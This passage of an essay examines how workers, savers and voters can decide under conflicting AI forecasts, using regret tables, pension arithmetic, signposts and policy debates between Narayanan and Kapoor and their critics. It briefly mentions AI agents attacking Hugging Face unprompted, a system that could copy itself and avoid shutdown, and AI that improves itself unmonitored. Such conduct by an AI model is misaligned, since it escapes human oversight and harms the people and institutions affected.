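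Many medical students had similar worries. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong et al., 2019) surveyed 322 students. Only 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. About a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit et al., 2020) surveyed 484 students, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider the specialty. Neither survey shows how much of this worry came from Hinton's remark, or which specialties the students eventually entered.

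Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. American regulators had approved more than 700 AI tools for radiology, but in one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

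A student in 2016 had good reason to take Hinton seriously about image recognition. In the field's best-known contest, the winning program's error rate had fallen from about 26% in 2011 to less than 4% in 2015. She could reasonably have concluded that software would read many kinds of scans well during her career. But his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on how quickly hospitals and regulators would accept the software, how many scans doctors would order, and what else radiologists do. He had no special knowledge of these matters, and she could have learned something about them by spending a day in a radiology department.

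She also had to consider when she would be working. An American medical graduate needed about five more years of training, so she would have started work around 2021, when Hinton's shorter deadline ran out, and might not retire until the 2050s. She had reason to doubt that hospitals would stop needing radiologists by 2021, but much less reason to assume that they would need as many in 2040. She has been fortunate so far, but she is only about five years into a career that could last 35. Hinton's warning may even have helped her, because any students it put off would not be competing with her for jobs.

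The radiology forecast can't show how often such forecasts fail, because people remember it for failing so visibly. A fair count would include every occupation that prominent AI researchers in 2016 expected AI to replace. Radiologists are also a poor stand-in for the junior office workers in Amodei's forecast, because they are highly trained specialists and hospitals still need a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis. A company can give a new complaints handler's work to software without a medical regulator's approval.

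## How to act without knowing which forecast is right

People only need to predict the future well enough to rank their options. A medical student choosing a specialty in 2016 had to decide whether radiology was still a better choice for her than her second favourite, say cardiology. She could do that without knowing when software would read scans as well as a radiologist. If she would have preferred radiology whether demand for radiologists fell by a tenth or by a quarter, she didn't need to work out which of those forecasts was right.

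Rough beliefs are often enough to act on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) describes a player who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two reflects the player's ignorance, which a single probability would hide. A gambler who would bet on a star only if its chance were above 70% can decline without seeing the other sides, but one who needed 50% would have to look further. Experts' opinions about AI are messier than a die, and Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always limits on a probability when experts conflict. He still recommends asking anyone who states an AI risk how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

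Planners faced the same problem long before the AI boom. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British task force faced a long voyage, and everyone knew which forces would fight. Sceptics at the think tank RAND challenged their colleagues to predict the result using computer simulations of war. The modellers declined, saying their models provided insight, not predictions. A more useful question was whether the models could help Britain decide which forces to send, since a good choice might work however the war unfolded in many of the possible cases.

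Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a planning method called *robust decision making*. They wrote RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for cases of *deep uncertainty*, in which people don't know or can't agree on how the main forces interact, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. The AI dispute involves all three. They look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. In a trial on economic development and the environment, they simulated many futures and rejected one candidate strategy after another. The strategy they kept set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to meet them within cost limits. It did well under four different sets of values but would still fail in a few futures.

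### Three rules for choosing

*Expected value* is the average payoff of an option, with each possible payoff weighted by its probability. According to *Value utility a history*, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat calculated a kind of expected value to divide the stakes of an interrupted game based on each player's chance of winning from that point on, and Christiaan Huygens set out a version in 1657. When the payoffs measure how much someone values the outcomes, economists and philosophers call the average expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally, but lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it.

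The other two rules need no probabilities. Under *maximin*, a person picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* credits the rule to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who adapted it from John von Neumann's work on games.

*Minimax regret* goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 paper *The Theory of Statistical Decision*. *Regret* here means a gap between payoffs and not a feeling:

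regret = best payoff available in that future − payoff of the chosen option in that future

A person works out each option's regret in every future, meaning how much worse it would turn out than the best option for that future, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends this rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and mentions that RAND's analysts use it a lot.

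### A worker's choice

A 35-year-old who handles insurance claims and has some savings might face any of three futures. If displacement is fast, software takes over most of her job within five years. If change is gradual, the job shifts over a decade or two, and people who use the new tools do well. If there is little change, her work stays much as it is. She can retrain fully for another occupation, stay and add skills, or change nothing.

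The illustrative payoffs below run from 0 to 100 and reflect everything she cares about, including pay, security and the cost of training. Regrets are in brackets.

| Option | Fast displacement | Gradual change | Little change | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain fully | 60 (0) | 40 (25) | 30 (40) | 30 | 40 |
| Stay and add skills | 45 (15) | 65 (0) | 60 (10) | 45 | 15 |
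| Change nothing | 10 (50) | 50 (15) | 70 (0) | 10 | 50 |

If she retrains and little changes, she gets 30 when she could have had 70, so her regret is 40. If she adds skills, her regret is at most 15 and her payoff is at least 45. Both worst cases are better than those of any other option, so she would choose adding skills under either rule, although it is the best option in only one of the three futures.

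To use expected value she needs probabilities, but not exact ones. Suppose she gives fast displacement a probability p and splits the rest evenly between the other two futures. The expected values are then:

- retrain fully: 60p + 35(1 − p)
- stay and add skills: 45p + 62.5(1 − p)

These are equal when p is about 65%, so retraining is the best choice only if she thinks fast displacement is more likely than that. By the same calculation, changing nothing is best only if she puts the probability of little change above about 71%. Both figures assume she splits the remaining probability evenly. Other splits have little effect on the first, which stays between 62.5 and 67%, but could put the second anywhere from 60 to 78%.

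A worker who sees a 10% chance that AI will displace workers quickly and a colleague who sees a 50% chance could both sign up for the same course without first settling who is right.

### Where the rules go wrong

The payoffs are guesses, and changing them can change the answer. If demand for people in the new occupation boomed, retraining might have a payoff of 90 in a future of fast displacement. She would then need to think that future only 38% likely for retraining to have the highest expected value. Minimax regret would also favour retraining, with a maximum regret of 40 against 45. But if AI soon reached the new occupation too, retraining might have a payoff of only 30. Adding skills would then be better in all three futures, whatever probabilities she gave them. What she retrains for may therefore matter more than when AGI arrives. She can test her choice by changing the numbers she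 trusts least and seeing whether the best option changes, as the RAND team did with a computer.

Regret also depends on which options a person lists. *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, a set of study notes, includes the standard objection that adding an irrelevant option can change the recommendation. Suppose the claims handler adds a fourth option, putting all her savings into an AI company, which pays 100 in a future of fast displacement and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 70, so she won't choose it. But the best payoff under fast displacement is now 100, which raises the largest regret of adding skills to 55, while that of retraining stays at 40. Retraining is now the recommended choice, only because she listed a gamble she rejects. She can reduce this problem by listing only options she would seriously consider, but she can't remove it.

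Maximin isn't affected by the gamble, but it can be far too cautious. If the payoff from adding skills under fast displacement were 29 instead of 45, its worst payoff would be one point below retraining's. Under maximin, she would then have to retrain, however unlikely fast displacement was, and give up 25 or 30 points in the other two futures. The Delft slides mention a compromise by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who weighted each option's best and worst payoffs by a "coefficient of optimism". With the original table, changing nothing beats adding skills only if she gives the best payoff more than 87.5% of the weight.

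If a worker treats the three futures as equally likely because she has no reason to favour any, their probabilities depend on how she divides them. Splitting fast displacement into a version with generous state support and one without gives her four futures and raises displacement's share from a third to a half. The mathematician John Milnor's 1951 RAND paper, *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by stating the properties a good rule should have. She doesn't have to choose between the rules if they all lead to the same option. If they don't, she learns that her choice depends on how much risk she can bear.

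Someone without savings can bear little loss. Two years of full-time retraining might put her in debt, which could take 20 points off its payoff in every future. Retraining would then always be worse than adding skills, which makes her decision easier only by removing an option. If she also works two jobs and has no time for a course, changing nothing may be her only option, and a decision rule can't help her. An employer that trains people in paid hours, or a government that pays for courses and living costs, would help her more than a better forecast.

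### Whether to keep paying into a pension

Some people who work on AI risk have answered the Irish Times's pension question for themselves. One of them writes in the essay *No one in my org puts money in their pension* that nobody at his workplace pays in more than the minimum, despite government incentives, because they all doubt they will need the money.

Suppose a saver puts €1,000 into a fund that earns 3% a year after inflation. After 30 years she has about €2,430 in today's money. If she sees a 30% chance that savings won't matter by then, because everyone has died or goods have become free, the expected value is 70% of that, or about €1,700. That equals a return of 1.8% a year on money that is certain to be useful. A chance q that the money will be useless after 30 years multiplies each year's growth factor by (1 − q)^(1/30), so a 30% chance lowers the yearly return by about 1.2 percentage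 points and a 10% chance lowers it by about 0.35.

Savers find similar differences between cheap and expensive funds. These deserve some attention, but few people stop saving because their fund charges an extra 1%. If a 10% chance of extinction per decade, roughly Hubinger's figure, continued for three decades, the total would be 27%, so the larger loss already allows for a rather pessimistic view. The total chance over those three decades would have to reach about 59% before the average return fell to zero. If her employer matches each euro she pays in, that affects the result more than most forecasts do, because it doubles her money on the first day.

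The calculation leaves out futures in which savings matter more than usual. If AI pushes wages down while companies and their shareholders do well, someone who owns shares will have an income when many workers don't. The future Amodei describes, with a fast-growing economy and a fifth of people out of work, would be an example. If the saver gives a 30% chance to savings being useless, 20% to each euro being twice as valuable to her, and 50% to an ordinary retirement, the average value of a euro is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.9, and the loss shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.35. If each euro were two and a half times as valuable in the 20% case, the loss would disappear. Share prices might also collapse, or governments might tax wealth heavily or pay everyone an income, so these numbers are no more reliable than the claims handler's.

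The possibility of losing a job soon affects where to keep savings more than whether to save. Many pension schemes penalize or forbid early withdrawal. A commenter on the pension essay wanted to weigh those penalties against the chance of needing the money in different futures, but found this tricky. The commenter also sees an advantage in retirement accounts, because officials are less likely to count them when assessing how much money someone currently has. A worker who fears dismissal within five years might still build up accessible savings before putting more into a pension than her employer matches.

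None of this helps a person whose wages are gone by the 25th of the month. A small reserve that covers a broken boiler helps her more than the best investment allocation for 2056. But if her employer contributes to a workplace pension, a newspaper column about AI causing human extinction is a poor reason to opt out, because she would also lose the employer's contribution.

### Steps that can be undone, and steps that pay anyway

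Adding skills comes out best in the table partly because the claims handler can still retrain next year. An evening course takes some money and a few months of her evenings, whereas resigning, borrowing to retrain or cashing in a pension is hard to undo. When forecasts disagree this much, a step that leaves later choices open should count for more than a simple payoff table shows.

Waiting can be irreversible too. A couple who put off having children until the experts agree may no longer be able to have them. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* argues that people should heavily discount predictions of extinction when planning their lives, and perhaps even treat them as a category of their own. That advice seems strongest for choices like having children, where people who acted on a mistaken forecast would lose a great deal and could not get the years back.

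A *hedge* is a step that helps if the main plan fails. The pension essay recalls a government economist who dismissed early reports of a virus in China as media hype. A few weeks later, the essay's writer found his housemate carrying crates of canned food to his room. The housemate didn't have to believe that a pandemic was likely, because he could eat the food either way and would be glad to have it if one came.

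For workers, hedges of this kind include keeping in touch with former colleagues, learning a task that several employers need, and avoiding large new monthly payments. Most of these cost little, so people without savings can use them. They are harder for someone who can't move. A nurse whose visa ties her to one hospital can't simply apply elsewhere, but she can find out now which other employers could sponsor her. For a man who cares for his mother in a small town, every local office job may depend on the same company. Joining a union may be his best hedge, since it doesn't require him to leave.

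### Signs chosen in advance

People who wait for "more evidence" without saying what would count can keep putting off a decision. RAND's Assumption-Based Planning, which the US Army used to revise its plans after the Cold War, can help prevent this. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, identify those that could fail during its lifetime, and choose *signposts*, events that would show an assumption is failing. They also decide in advance what they will do if a signpost appears.

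The claims handler's plan assumes that insurers will still need people like her for years. She might choose three signs that they won't:

- her employer stops replacing colleagues who leave
- local advertisements for claims handlers halve within a year while those for other office jobs hold steady
- software settles a batch of her own closed cases with hardly any corrections

A useful sign is much more likely in one future than in the others. Suppose she starts with a 30% chance of fast displacement, and each sign is twice as likely in that future as in the other two. One sign raises her estimate to 46%, and a second raises it to 63%. It passes 65%, the point at which retraining becomes the better choice, only after the third. But if her employer stopped hiring because the software worked so well, those two events count as closer to one sign than two. A new record on a famous AI test would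 barely change her estimate, because records will also fall if change is gradual.

She needs signs that appear early enough to act on. If the course takes two years and starts each September, a wave of dismissals comes too late. She should also set a date, say, the end of 2029, when she can lower her estimate and check less often if none of the signs has appeared.

If she had no savings, she would need earlier signs and smaller responses, because she couldn't support herself through two years of study. A sign that called for something she couldn't do would only frighten her. When her employer stops replacing people who leave, for example, she could ask to transfer to a team that handles disputed claims.

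### How much time forecasts deserve

The table also shows the most a forecast could be worth to her. If she thinks the three futures equally likely, adding skills has an expected payoff of 56.7. If an infallible adviser told her which future was coming, she could choose the option with a payoff of 60, 65 or 70, an average of 65. Perfect knowledge, which no one can offer, is therefore worth 8.3 points to her. A podcast in which two experts disagree about 2035 is worth far less, unless it could move her estimate past 65 or 71%.

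She could reasonably check her three signs every few months, reread her plan once a year, and otherwise treat AI forecasts as entertainment or part of following the news. People who enjoy forecasts, or whose work depends on them, will spend more time on them. Everyone else will usually benefit more from spending that time on the course itself.

This is the only advice that costs nothing, and it helps people with the fewest options most, because they are the most likely to read alarming forecasts they can do nothing about. Véliz told The Irish Times that fear can paralyse people, or make them willing to hand power to those who promise safety. Her second worry is about politics, where people with no savings have as many votes as anyone else.

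### Precaution as public policy

No one can hedge privately against human extinction. The usual argument for public precaution is that even a small chance of an enormous loss justifies a large effort to prevent it. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction equals 80 million expected deaths. *AI might kill everyone* puts the chance at only 1 or 2%, but argues that people should do much more about it "whether one's P(doom) is 1% or 60%".

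Some economic models support very large spending on reducing the risk from AI. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a post on an investment newsletter, describes one in which measures that halve the risk justify spending 15.3% of national output each year, about four times what the United States spends on defence. If the initial risk is half as large, the figure is still 8.3%, which fits the view that the exact probability hardly matters. If the measures remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure is 5.9%. But the model assumes that money can reduce the risk by a known amount, and nobody has shown that it can.

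History also supports precaution. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recalls Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it was 15, and fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world, and the physics was well understood compared with AI, yet they underestimated the yield by a factor of two and a half.

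In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the underlying calculation and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as almost infinitely bad, because it prevents every future life, then any probability above zero makes preventing it everyone's first priority all the time. Minimax regret has the same problem, because the largest regret in the table will always be the one for extinction. A government following the rule would therefore choose whatever reduces that risk, no matter what else it had to give up.

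The wager objection is weaker against people who count only those alive today, since 80 million expected deaths is a large but finite number. For them, the case for a precaution depends on how much harm it does and how much risk it removes. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause delays by one year cures that would have prevented a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths. Six million more people would die. To save as many in expectation, the pause must cut the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points. That is less than a two-hundredth of the risk for someone who shares the worried group's 20% estimate from the 2023 study, but more than half of it for someone who shares the sceptics' 0.12%. So the claim that 1% and 60% justify the same policy holds for measures that do little harm, but not for those that do a lot, as a pause could.

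Restrictions can also fail or cause harm. The American government once limited exports of encryption software and proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, so that criminals couldn't hide. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

### Policies that help in many futures

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They don't expect experts to agree, and they doubt that governments can simply compromise between forecasts, because a defence against one danger may worsen another. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few organisations might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate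 power and leave many users depending on the same few models, with the same flaws.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls the aim *resilience*, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. It lists policies that it argues nobody will regret: protecting the free press and whistleblowers, funding research on AI risks, requiring developers to disclose more, requiring incident reports, and building early-warning systems. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen their orders, which works against a terrorist whether or not he used AI.

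Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce the uncertainty itself. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and more measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger of an AI that pursues the wrong goals is similar, in that research could show whether the true risk is zero. The comparison supports doing research, but studying AI could add to the danger in a way that watching an asteroid does not, because researchers may have to build more capable systems to learn how they behave.

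The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls AI abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and he is open to governments stopping companies from selling AI with such abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a restriction needs more justification the more it rests on harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses the normal legislative process. They add that nuclear controls work as well as they do because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are, by their estimate, only months behind the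 best ones. If restrictions delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and schools against attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software that finds security flaws. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the adjustment was difficult, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

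There are still several objections to relying on resilience. Resilience means recovering from harm, which is impossible after extinction. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and then overcome obstacles that now look solid. If that is right, patching hospitals' software won't save anyone. The break-in at Hugging Face, two months after the reply to Thompson, partly supports each side. Better defences would have helped, whoever was attacking. But Kapoor and Narayanan were mainly answering fears about people misusing AI, and in this case no person had told the agents to attack.

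Some items on the list could lead to regret. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend open models and competition between companies, though they concede that these policies might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. A voter who takes superintelligence seriously will still see these policies as a bet on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. Releasing an open model fails the test of reversibility, because the model can't be recalled.

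Finally, resilience needs many institutions to cooperate for years, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that American governments are bad at this kind of cooperation, so a voter who supports resilience over restriction could end up with neither.

Forecasters who disagree about advanced AI still support some of the same policies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025) lists measures that both camps accept, such as independent audits, keeping AI from running critical systems by itself, and preventing it from improving itself unmonitored. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support "radical efforts to preserve optionality", which means keeping governments able to act later. That could include giving them the staff and legal powers to inspect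 AI companies, even if officials hardly use those powers at first.

Laws can contain signposts as well. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) suggest a climate policy that secures cuts in emissions but has a safety valve, which relaxes the rules if the cost climbs too high. An AI law could work the other way round, starting with light duties and making them stricter if independent testers find, for example, that a system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Someone who expects this next year could support the law for its protection, and so could someone who thinks it will never happen, because she would expect the duties to stay light.

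A voter can ask a candidate who supports any AI policy whether they would still want it if the forecast they believe turned out to be wrong. A candidate who wants to ban superintelligence should be able to say what people would lose from the ban if the danger is small, and one who wants to build it first should be able to say what would make him stop. A worker who can't afford to retrain or save may also want to ask who will pay for her course and her rent if the forecasts of fast progress are right.
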